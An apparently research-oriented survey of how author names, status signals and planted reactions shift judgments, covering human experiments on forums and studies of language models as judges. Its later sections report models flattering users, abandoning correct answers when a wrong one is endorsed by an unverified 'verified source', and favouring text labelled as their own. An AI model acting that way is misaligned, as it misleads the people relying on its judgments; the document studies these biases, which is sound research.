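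People's judgments of a proposal depended on their political views as well as their nationality. The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, meaning more willing to make concessions for peace. Jewish hawks, who shared the government's nationality but opposed such concessions, thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Arabs thought the same of its effects on their own people and adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. Economists' reactions to the same thinkers similarly depended on the economists' political orientation.

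It can be reasonable to distrust an opponent's proposal. Negotiators usually draft terms that suit their own side, and a phrase about borders or security might hide a disadvantage that a reader would miss. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) makes this point about proposals of uncertain value, where other people's support is useful information. Maoz and colleagues' third study examined whether readers interpret the same terms differently depending on the author. If they do, reactive devaluation would work much like the label in Cohen's job training study, and careful readers could show it too. The experiments therefore establish that readers devalued the plans, but not that they were wrong to. Researchers could test whether they were wrong by spelling out what each term would mean in practice and seeing whether the devaluation disappears.

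An opponent's reaction to a proposal can affect how people rate it, even when the opponent didn't write it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had offered. Their opinion of it depended on whether the news report said the other side had accepted or rejected it.

However, partisans can also give weight to the other party's position instead of devaluing it. Cohen's labels always gave both parties' positions, so his results could have come from attraction to one party, aversion to the other, or both. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports an experiment in which partisans learned both parties' views and chose a position on a continuous scale instead of answering yes or no. They took both views into account, which could moderate their own. Hertz (2021) replicated the study and also found that people responded to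 leaders of both parties. Democrats and Republicans may therefore regard each other as less reliable sources without treating each other's support as a reason to oppose a policy. In a peace negotiation, people have more reason to suspect that whatever helps the other side hurts their own.

### Separating the author's side from the author's prestige

With two groups of readers and two sources, an experimenter can split a source effect into a part that all readers share and a part that depends on whose side the source is on. Let $D_L$ be liberals' support for a policy backed by Democrats minus their support for the same policy backed by Republicans, and let $D_C$ be the same difference among conservatives. Then

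$$\text{shared part} = \frac{D_L + D_C}{2}, \qquad \text{group part} = \frac{D_L - D_C}{2}$$

In Cohen's first study, $D_L$ was 2.31 and $D_C$ was −2.80. The shared part is therefore about −0.25 and the group part about 2.56. Almost all of the effect depended on whether the party was the student's own. If Cohen had tested equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and reported only the overall average, he would have found almost no source effect.

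The shared part includes any prestige that both groups recognize. In Huber's experiment, reviewers had no obvious reason to see Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua as members of opposing camps, so prestige was a natural explanation for the difference in how reviewers treated them. Trump and Biden were prominent politicians as well as party leaders, so their influence on participants from their own parties could have come from prestige as well as loyalty. Arceneaux (2025) points out in *Popularity or Partisanship* that readers on social media also see signs of partisanship and popularity together.

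An experiment can separate the effect of party from the effect of prestige only if it includes both eminent and unknown authors from each party. The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

| Author | Eminent | Unknown | Effect of eminence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the reader's side | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| On the opposing side | 50 | 55 | −5 |

In the full table, being on the reader's side adds 17.5 points on average and eminence adds only 2.5. An experimenter who compared only an eminent ally with an unknown opponent would find a gap of 20 points and might attribute it to prestige. Eminence hurts an opponent here, which could happen if readers know the eminent author mainly as a leader of the other side.

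The experimenter also needs to know each reader's side before they see the text, because the label could affect how people describe themselves afterwards. Smith and colleagues asked participants for their party only at the end, to avoid drawing attention to it. They then checked their results using the political views participants had reported when registering on the website, and found the same pattern.

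## Hidden status and planted reactions on argument forums

ChangeMyView, a section of the discussion site Reddit, has a simpler sign of status than a party label, which shows a politician's side as well as their prominence. People post an opinion they hold, and other users, called challengers, try to talk them out of it. A poster who changes their mind gives the challenger a point, and the forum shows each challenger's total beside their username. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) hid these totals for a random half of 19,965 challengers. Hiding them made no difference on average, though it seems to have helped users with a moderate number of points and hurt those with the most.

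### Ten weeks without visible points

The experiment ran from December 2020 to March 2021 and covered challengers who already had at least one point. The researchers sorted them into seven bands by points and drew half of each band at random, to divide the few users with very high totals evenly. The forum's software restored a user's total whenever they earned a new point, so the researchers ran a program every minute to remove it again.

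The moderators had agreed to the experiment, but nobody asked the users. Posters therefore had no reason to behave better than usual, whereas Huber's reviewers may have done so. The moderators had not agreed to a 2025 experiment on the same forum, in which researchers secretly posted AI-written replies.

The experiment hid the treated users' point totals but not their usernames, so regular readers could still recognize a well-known challenger. Because the forum shows no number for people without points, the treated users looked as if they had never persuaded anyone. The experiment therefore compares a user's real total with an apparent total of zero, and has no equivalent of a no-name arm.

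The outcome was each user's persuasion rate, the share of posts they challenged on which they earned a point. The last column of the table pools users with and without visible points.

| Points beforehand | Users | Change in persuasion rate when hidden | p-value | Success per post challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | −0.1 points | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | +1.2 points | 0.01 | 5.8% |
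| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 points | 0.04 | 6.5% |
| All | 19,965 | −0.1 points | 0.68 | 6.0% |

Hiding points raised the rate for moderate-status users by 84% relative to those whose points stayed visible, which implies a rise from about 1.4% to 2.6%. It lowered the rate for high-status users by 41%, from about 5.7% to 3.3%. The overall average doesn't show these opposite effects, but it would have been close to zero anyway, because 95% of the users had fewer than ten points and hiding so few made no detectable difference.

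### How far to trust the two effects

Manzoor and colleagues fixed the seven bands in advance but formed the three groups after seeing where the effect changed direction. Choosing boundaries this way tends to make differences look more reliable than they are. Even if the three groups had been planned, a standard correction for three tests would raise the p-values to 0.03 for moderate-status users and 0.13 for high-status users. Among the original seven bands, the smallest p-value was 0.019, which becomes 0.13 after correction for seven tests.

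A fairer approach is to test whether the effects in all seven bands could be zero, because the result doesn't depend on how anyone groups the bands. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is moderate evidence that the points influenced posters in at least one band, but weaker evidence about which users gained or lost. The high-status group had about 115 people on each side of the comparison, and its true loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4.6 percentage points.

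The effect also reverses abruptly between neighbouring bands. Hiding the total raised the persuasion rate by 1.6 percentage points for users with 30 to 39 points and lowered it by 2.2 for those with 40 to 49. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters overlook very small totals, think badly of modest ones and think better of users as totals grow from there. If so, the effect should change gradually, and it is hard to see why 39 points would count against someone and 41 in their favour. The two bands contain only 75 and 58 users, so the jump may be noise.

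Moderate-status users succeeded on 5.8% of the posts they challenged, yet their average persuasion rate was only about 2%, most likely because many of them challenged nobody during the ten weeks and were counted as having a rate of zero. If so, hiding the points could have changed the averages by changing who took part, for example if high-status users lost interest when their totals vanished. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share of moderate-status users who took part would have had to almost double.

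Challengers also compete, so one user's treatment can affect another's result. Suppose two equally good challengers answer the same post and the poster will reward only one of them. Each has a 5% chance of being rewarded if both totals are visible or both are hidden. If only one is visible, that user's chance rises to 7% and the other's falls to 3%. The experiment would then show that hiding a total lowers a user's chance by 4 percentage points, although hiding everyone's would change nothing. ChangeMyView posters can reward several challengers, which reduces the problem, but the 229 high-status users made 9,789 challenges between them and must often have answered the same posts. Manzoor and colleagues assumed that users did not affect each other and left the problem to later work.

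If high-status users do benefit from their status, posters were probably giving point totals too much weight. Users with at least 100 points succeeded on 6.9% of the posts they challenged, compared with 5.8% for users with fewer than ten. But the high-scoring users challenged 76 posts each on average, while those with fewer than ten points challenged about one. A high total therefore mainly reflected how much someone had argued. It also measured how often they had changed people's minds, which is different from how often they were right.

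### Long replies and rebuttals

Among users with at least 100 points, the loss from hiding the total was 6.5 percentage points larger for the quarter with the longest replies than for the quarter with the shortest (p = 0.018). Manzoor and colleagues interpret this as Chaiken's heuristic processing, arguing that a long reply takes effort to evaluate, so posters rely more on the number beside the name.

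Reasonable deference would produce the same result, because readers are likely to miss more flaws in a long argument and so have more reason to rely on the author's record. An experimenter would need to know how well posters had checked the replies to distinguish the two explanations.

The finding is fragile. This band had only 72 users, so each quarter would hold about 18, half of them with visible totals. Users also chose how much to write, and those who write at length may differ in other ways, such as the topics they choose. Manzoor and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and found no similar pattern among users with 10 to 19 points. A better test would give readers a short and a long version of the same argument, each with and without the author's status.

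They also measured how much posters argued back, using a language model trained to recognize when part of a poster's reply rebuts a passage in the challenger's text. When the totals were visible, posters rebutted more of what low- and moderate-status challengers wrote. They rebutted somewhat less of what high-status challengers wrote, but that difference was not significant. The model missed more than half of the rebuttals in a test, but the comparison is still fair if it missed them equally often in both groups.

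Manzoor and colleagues suggest that this extra scrutiny may explain the differences in persuasion. That explanation doesn't easily account for the low-status users, who were just as persuasive when their points were visible, even though they too faced more rebuttals.

### Hidden usernames on a news site

Sean Taylor, Lev Muchnik and two colleagues hid commenters' usernames from some viewers of a social news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT Sloan (2022), they recorded how more than 6,400 viewers responded to nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people over 89 weeks. Every comment was shown to some viewers with its author's name and to others with no name, a condition Huber's experiment also included for its one manuscript. In an earlier version of the study, which Taylor (2014) summarizes in *New Working Paper*, 5% of viewers couldn't see the name.

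When viewers could see commenters' names, people with good reputations, measured by their past upvotes, got more upvotes, while people with poor reputations got fewer upvotes and more downvotes. Viewers also voted faster when they saw a name. The researchers took this as a sign of snap judgement, though someone who recognizes a reliable author might sensibly decide faster too.

MIT Sloan reports that identity explained up to 61% of the variance in votes. This misdescribes the figure, as the calculation in Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, makes clear. The researchers estimated how strongly reputation predicted votes when the name was hidden ($\beta$), and how much stronger the relationship became when it was visible ($\gamma$). The percentage is the name's share of the total:

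$$\frac{|\gamma|}{|\beta| + |\gamma|}$$

| Relationship | Name hidden | Added by showing the name | Name's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and upvotes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 28% |
| Reputation and downvotes | −0.13 | −0.20 | 61% |
| Viewer's past exchange of votes with the author, and upvotes | 3.06 | 2.50 | 45% |

The whole model behind the 61% explained only about 4% of the variance in downvotes. Votes depend mostly on the comment itself or on chance.

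The figures support both sides of the dispute over whether readers follow prominent names or people become prominent by writing well. Authors with better reputations received more upvotes even from viewers who couldn't see who they were, and that part made up about 72% of the relationship between reputation and upvotes. The model also removes lasting differences between authors, so if some people always write better comments than others, the true share due to seeing the name is probably smaller.

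The result in the third row is harder to defend as reasonable deference. Viewers were more likely to upvote people who had upvoted them, and showing the author's name strengthened this tendency. An author's past votes for a viewer might indicate shared views, but they are a poor guide to the quality of a new comment. A simpler explanation is that viewers were returning a favour.

Chand and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and got a range of 26 to 60% for votes, close to the article's 28 to 61%. Their overall range was 15 to 60%, but the 15% refers to replies, which the article's range doesn't cover.

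### Random early votes

Forum readers see earlier readers' reactions as well as the author's name. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a single early vote. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments on a news site, according to MIT News. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that the researchers randomly gave 4,049 of the comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone.

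The planted upvote made later positive votes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The planted downvote had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people also downvoted the comment while others upvoted it to correct the score, and the two responses cancelled out. He and his colleagues found little sign that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

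Following an earlier vote can be sensible, but the planted votes contained no information, and in the final scores they looked like broad, independent agreement.

A larger experiment on Reddit produced only partly similar results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments and recorded the scores four days later. An upvote raised the average score of posts by 11% but did not reliably raise that of comments. A downvote lowered the average score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%.

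Reddit ranks posts by score, so an upvote also makes a post more visible, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to this extra visibility. On the site Muchnik studied, comments appeared newest first regardless of score, so his experiment is better evidence about judgement. Visibility may also explain the large loss for Reddit comments, because one downvote in a long discussion can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default.

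### Planted first comments on LessWrong

The only randomized test found on LessWrong itself examined the effect of a planted comment. In 2012 a user noticed that many of the forum's highest-scoring posts had a first comment beginning with the word "upvoted". The comment may have encouraged others to vote, or good posts may have attracted both the comment and the votes. *LW anchoring experiment* describes how the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen tried to separate the two explanations.

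He created a second account, Rhwawn, and gave it a history of ordinary comments. When he or one of several recruited authors published a post, the author flipped a coin to decide whether the account would leave an approving or a disapproving comment, with a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". A month later he recorded the post's karma. He never cast a vote, although TurnTrout, in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, later described the trial as if he had.

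| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 8 | 44 | 35.5 | 10 to 120 |
| Approving, without the top post | 7 | 33 | 22 | 10 to 62 |
| Disapproving | 9 | 21 | 19 | 9 to 45 |

The posts with approving comments averaged 23 more karma. Without one post by the popular blogger Scott Alexander, under his username Yvain, the means differ by 12 and the medians by only 3.

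gwern's statistical model put the difference at 22 points, with a 95% interval from −11 to 55. When he replaced Yvain's score with the average of the other posts in its group, the estimate fell to 12.5, with an interval from −7 to 32. Both intervals include zero. A test that uses only the ranking of the posts gave p-values of 0.11 with Yvain's post and 0.20 without it.

One of gwern's analyses produced a p-value of about two in a million, even without Yvain's post. It treated karma as a count of independent events, which would make the variance of the scores about equal to their mean. Among the posts with disapproving comments, the variance was more than six times the mean, so that p-value is far too small. gwern concluded that there may or may not be an effect.

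He also thought that a difference of ten points would be too small to matter. But more than half the posts in the trial finished with 20 points or fewer, so ten points would have been a large change for a typical author. Scores varied so much that the trial could hardly have detected a difference of that size. An effect would have needed to exceed 20 points to have a good chance of showing up.

Other weaknesses came out when gwern (2013) posted the results in *LW anchoring experiment* on LessWrong. At least one recruited author had forgotten to leave the comments on most of his posts. One reader thought the stock reasons sounded so nonsensical that people might not have taken the comments as praise or criticism, but voters did treat the two kinds differently. The disapproving comments ended at about −6 karma on average and the approving ones near zero. Readers who rejected an unfair criticism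 may have upvoted the post to compensate, or the forum may have hidden the comment before many people saw it. The trial also had no group of posts without a planted comment, so it couldn't show whether praise raised karma or criticism lowered it.

Every post in the trial carried its real author's name, so the trial did not test whether LessWrong's readers defer to prominent authors. It also did not test approval from a prominent user, since Rhwawn was close to unknown. One commenter remarked that a respected member's agreement is useful evidence, while the same words from an unknown account are noise.

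### Karma as a measure of judgement

These experiments show why karma is a poor outcome measure for an attribution experiment, since it depends on how many people read a post as well as what they think of it. Suppose a fifth of readers vote. A post with 200 readers, where 80% of the votes are positive, gets 32 upvotes and 8 downvotes and ends at 24. A post with 50 readers who all like it ends at 10. If a famous name attracted the extra readers, the first post would end with more karma even though its readers thought less of it.

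Scores are also very uneven. Most posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands, so an average can depend on which group happened to get the high-scoring posts. Yvain's post had the same effect on a smaller scale.

LessWrong shows the author's name and the existing karma above the text of a comment, though users can choose to hide names. TurnTrout argued that readers should form their own opinion first, and proposed moving these signals below the text and hiding scores for the first hour. People who replied to him defended the current order, saying that nobody can read everything and karma helps them choose. One suggested a randomized test of the new layout, but another, who had spent hundreds of hours on such tests, said he had learned almost nothing from them.

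Some replies also described votes that depended on more than the voter's opinion of the text. One person upvotes comments that seem unfairly downvoted, then often withdraws the vote once others have raised the score. Another looks harder for flaws in posts with high karma, because exposing one there earns more status. A famous name could change a post's karma through any of these habits. A private rating from readers who haven't seen the score would avoid most of them.

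## Language models judging texts under different author labels

Each request to a language model can start a new conversation with no memory of the others, so the model can judge the same text afresh under every author name, while a person can do so under only one. When reader $i$ is a model, an experimenter can therefore measure the source effect for that one reader, $Y_i(t, \text{famous}) - Y_i(t, \text{unknown})$.

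Models generate words partly at random, so the experimenter usually has to run each version of the text repeatedly and compare the average ratings. Repetition makes the estimate for that model more precise, but ten thousand ratings from one model are still closer to a very accurate measurement of one person's opinion than to a survey of ten thousand people.

These effects matter to human readers because models increasingly select and summarize what people read. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used in this way favor some sources over others, which affects what they write. A summary that mentions no authors can still reflect their prestige if that prestige influenced what the model included. Peer reviewers use models too. *Prestige over merit* cites an estimate that models may have substantially modified up to 17% of the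 sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences.

### A model as editor and reviewer

For *Prestige over merit*, Anthony Howell and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined each article with 40 invented names and four real universities, and repeated every combination 50 times. This produced 80,000 named versions, and they added 500 without an author. The names varied in gender and race. The universities were either high-prestige (Harvard and Stanford) or low-prestige (Bridgewater State and California State, Stanislaus).

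The model judged every version both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer, with a separate request for each question.

| Outcome | Effect of a low-prestige university |
|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −1.0% |
| Reviewer's quality score | −0.6% |
| Editor rejects without review | +0.02 percentage points (not significant) |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 percentage points |

On a score of 85, a 1% penalty is less than one point. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields, from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences, and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The increase in reviewer rejections, from 6.7% to 7.2%, was only just significant (p = 0.045).

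Gender and race changed the scores by 0.3% or less and had no significant overall effect on rejections. But a woman's name, compared with a man's, raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.6 points more at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones.

These effects are tiny compared with the 43-point gap in Huber's experiment, but that doesn't show that models are fairer than people. Howell and colleagues varied universities rather than fame, and they used articles that a selective journal had already accepted. When acting as an editor, the model never rejected a physical or social science article, so those decisions couldn't vary with the name. The researchers expect a larger penalty for weaker manuscripts. No human reviewers judged the same versions.

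Their most prominent result is less secure. Showing any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But the no-name rate of 8.2% is 41 rejections out of 500, only about eight more than we would expect at 6.7%. By my rough calculation, the margin of error is about 2 points. The published margin is much smaller because the researchers grouped responses by author name when calculating it, which is unreliable here because all 500 no-name responses form a single group.

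Howell and colleagues describe the prestige penalty as bias because the text was identical whichever university was named, so the university carried no information about the text's quality. But the model couldn't tell this from the prompt, so it could reasonably have treated the university as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that models misjudge how strongly an author's affiliation indicates quality. The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. If GPT-4o-mini has similar associations, at least part of its penalty could come from giving prestige too much weight.

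Deleting authors' names is also not enough to hide them from a model. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten articles until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. Gloire and Mitra (2026) found in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* that models can narrow down the likely authors from a title and abstract alone.

A model's scores can also hide a source effect. *Prestige over merit* describes an audit of nine models in which preferences that hardly showed in the scores appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible score. Suppose a model gives an unknown author's paper a 90% chance of scoring 7 and a 10% chance of scoring 8, and gives a famous author's paper chances of 60% and 40%. If the model always reports the most likely score, both papers get a 7, although their expected scores are 7.1 and 7.4.

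### Speakers who don't fit their statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects on political statements. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, then had the same models rate their agreement with each statement under ten source conditions, including no source, "a person", and a person from China, France or the United States.

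When the statements had no source attached, average agreement was usually above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 percentage points across all topics. The drops were mostly larger for statements about international politics.

| Model | Change from no source to "a person from China", international politics |
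|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Whether a nationality label raised or lowered agreement depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to a Chinese person and slightly lower scores to those attributed to an American. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". The explanation it generated was that the statement didn't match the American system.

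Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate a speaker with the position of the speaker's government and then evaluate the statement from that position. In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with an argument for Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the argument was attributed to a Chinese person, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle.

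This is hard to defend as reasonable deference. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwan's independence is departing from the expected position, perhaps at some personal risk. If anything, that should make the argument more credible, just as criticism of mainstream economics is more credible from an insider. The model's answer seems to reflect whether a Chinese person would say this, although the question was whether the model agreed.

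In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) also thinks such examples reflect the fit between speaker and claim more than hostility to a nationality. He first explored the idea in 26 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o about political arguments. Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on public debt at 0.65 out of 1 without a source, and at 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Its stated reason was that his change of position made the case more credible. Yet it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. However, Loi showed the labels one after another in the same conversation, so the model had access to its earlier ratings, and the order may have affected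 the results.

He then ran a preregistered study with a separate request for each rating. The models included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest in any of the experiments described here. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about American AI policy, attributed to either the antiwar group CODEPINK or the College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
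|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

The difference between the two organizations' ratings depended on the argument, with an interaction of −0.30, so a general preference for one organization doesn't fully explain the results. The interaction fits the idea that the model rated the national security argument lower because CODEPINK was an unlikely source for it. But the organizations also differ in expertise and familiarity, and Loi found an unequal effect even between two German groups on the same side of a debate. He included no condition without a source, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it.

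GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, showed no interaction above 0.05, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both did on German and Swiss topics, so newer models are not always less sensitive to the source.

Loi thinks models should take sources into account. When a claim can't be checked directly, he argues, it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. He objects that the models combine three questions in one score: whether the source would really say this, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. An experimenter could ask the three separately. Names should affect ratings of credibility, but an effect on ratings of the reasoning would be harder to justify.

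### Fallacies under human and AI labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5.

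| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The labels made little difference to sound comments, which averaged 3.84. Labelling the comments as human therefore shrank the effect of argument quality from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Careful checking should have the opposite effect. Participants who saw either of the two labels with higher ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have checked less carefully.

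The unlabelled comments got surprisingly low ratings. People probably assume that a person wrote an ordinary news comment, so a label confirming this should hardly change their judgement. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a policy message as written by a human or an AI made almost no difference to how persuasive it was. Their experiment measured changes in opinion and this one measured ratings of logic, but an effect of almost a full point needs replication.

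GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. Their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons. The result was similar when Nahar and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step or to act as experts.

The models were more consistent than people but no better at recognizing fallacies. Gemini rated sound comments 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, and the other two models rated them about 0.7 points higher. For people who saw no label, the difference was about 1.4 points.

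### Literary style under human and AI labels

Author labels influenced models more than they influenced people in a study of literary style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in 99 styles. They paired 30 of the retellings, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They had 556 people and 13 models choose the better example of each style, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

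| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55% | 49% |
| Correct labels | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped labels | 62% | 64% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 14 percentage points and the models' by 34. All 13 models favoured the text labelled as human-written. Queneau's fame doesn't explain this preference, because it was about as strong when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

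Style is partly a matter of taste, but one exercise had a clear rule that the story must not contain the letter "e". GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI and 64% when it was labelled as human, while people chose it 39% and 18% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 choices. Language models often struggle with individual letters, so they may have relied on the label because they couldn't check the rule. This would also help explain why labels mattered less for the fallacies, which the models could partly detect. But the two studies used different models, so we can't be sure that the task made the difference.

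### Deferring to a source and agreeing with the user

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, separated sycophancy from deference to a cited source. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a wrong answer, endorsed either by "the verified source" or by the user, who claimed to be an expert.

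In seven of the eight models, the source's endorsement overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. It usually had more influence than the user's endorsement. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers with either endorsement than with none. The models' only evidence that the source was verified was the word "verified", which anyone can type, although trusting a source that has been verified can be sensible.

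Kumar and Chopra also tested whether the two kinds of agreement work differently inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated the average change in activations when a prompt included the source's endorsement. They scaled this change to length 1, giving a direction $\hat{v}$, and removed that component from the activations $h$:

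$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

They did the same for the user's endorsement. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, in percentage points.

| Direction removed | Change in following a wrong source | Change in following a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −70 | −17 |
| User | −11 | −42 |

Each removal mainly reduced the matching kind of agreement, and two other models showed the same pattern. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as deferential to sources. An attribution experiment also has to separate deference to sources from flattery of users. A prompt such as "I loved this essay by a famous researcher" combines the author's status with the user's opinion, and either could raise the rating.

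### From models to people

Models learn from human writing, so a source effect in a model suggests that people's writing contains the same association, but it doesn't show how strongly people act on it. Further training can hide the association, so a model that shows no effect is weak evidence that people would show none. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but not bias towards prestigious universities, which could explain why prestige had the clearest effect in their results.

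*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that all eight models it tested differed from humans in judging whether a reply would change someone's mind. Both models and people were less likely to judge a reply persuasive when the original post was longer, but the effect was more than three times as strong in the models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another source's. Actual authorship made no significant difference. This effect has no obvious human counterpart, because people usually remember what they have written and would rarely believe a false label.

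Small changes to a prompt can affect a language model's judgment of a text as much as the author's name does. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found that the order and labels of the options changed the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't solve the problem.

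The choice of model can even reverse the result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without seeing the views of several named people. Including those views made the group's influence look larger with some models and smaller with others.

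## Choosing texts, names and participants for a test of AI safety readers

Nobody appears to have run an attribution experiment on AI safety readers, and experiments on language models can't establish how these readers react to names. But these readers have argued for years about whether people in the field defer too much to prominent figures, and their disagreements help show what an experiment should measure.

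### The dispute over Yudkowsky

Garfinkel (2022) set out the complaint in detail in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He considered deference reasonable for people who don't know much about a subject, but he worried that newcomers were adopting extreme pessimism from a few highly visible people, either directly or from others who had deferred to them.

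Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky was a list of past predictions. At about 20, for example, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel himself called the list cherry-picked. A list of misses can't show how often someone is wrong, which a reader needs to know to decide how much weight a name deserves.

Garfinkel had less evidence that people were deferring, mainly his own impressions and some anecdotes. In the discussion that followed, he pointed to the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Yudkowsky expressed his pessimism without substantial new arguments. Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact. He may be right, but he was guessing how readers would have reacted to another name, and only an experiment could check that.

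One critic agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but thought Garfinkel's conclusion was far too strong. The critic argued that anyone who develops new ideas will make some bad predictions, while people with no bad predictions have often made no bold claims. On this view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of discounting him. Another participant replied that the exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. If AI had a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from pandemics would matter in only one possible future in 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance were 50%.

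An experiment should therefore measure interest and belief separately. If a famous name makes people want to read more but doesn't change their probabilities, they are deferring in the way the critic recommends. Garfinkel worries about readers who adopt the famous person's probabilities.

### Reading with the names hidden

Forum users also disagree about the effect of names. In *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, one user remembered merely good posts by well-known people getting far more upvotes within hours than equally good posts by others, but gave no examples. A LessWrong user who switched from his real name to a pseudonym noticed that people responded differently to his comments, but that the difference faded over time.

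*[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* proposed making every new post anonymous for some weeks and allowing votes only during that time. If authors received about as many upvotes as before, readers were probably judging each post independently. Commenters pointed out that the comparison would have to allow for the number of views, that some posts make sense only to readers who know the author's earlier work, and that high-status authors on the site usually do write better posts. The proposal would also compare different posts written at different times. Hiding the names on a random half of new posts would solve that problem.

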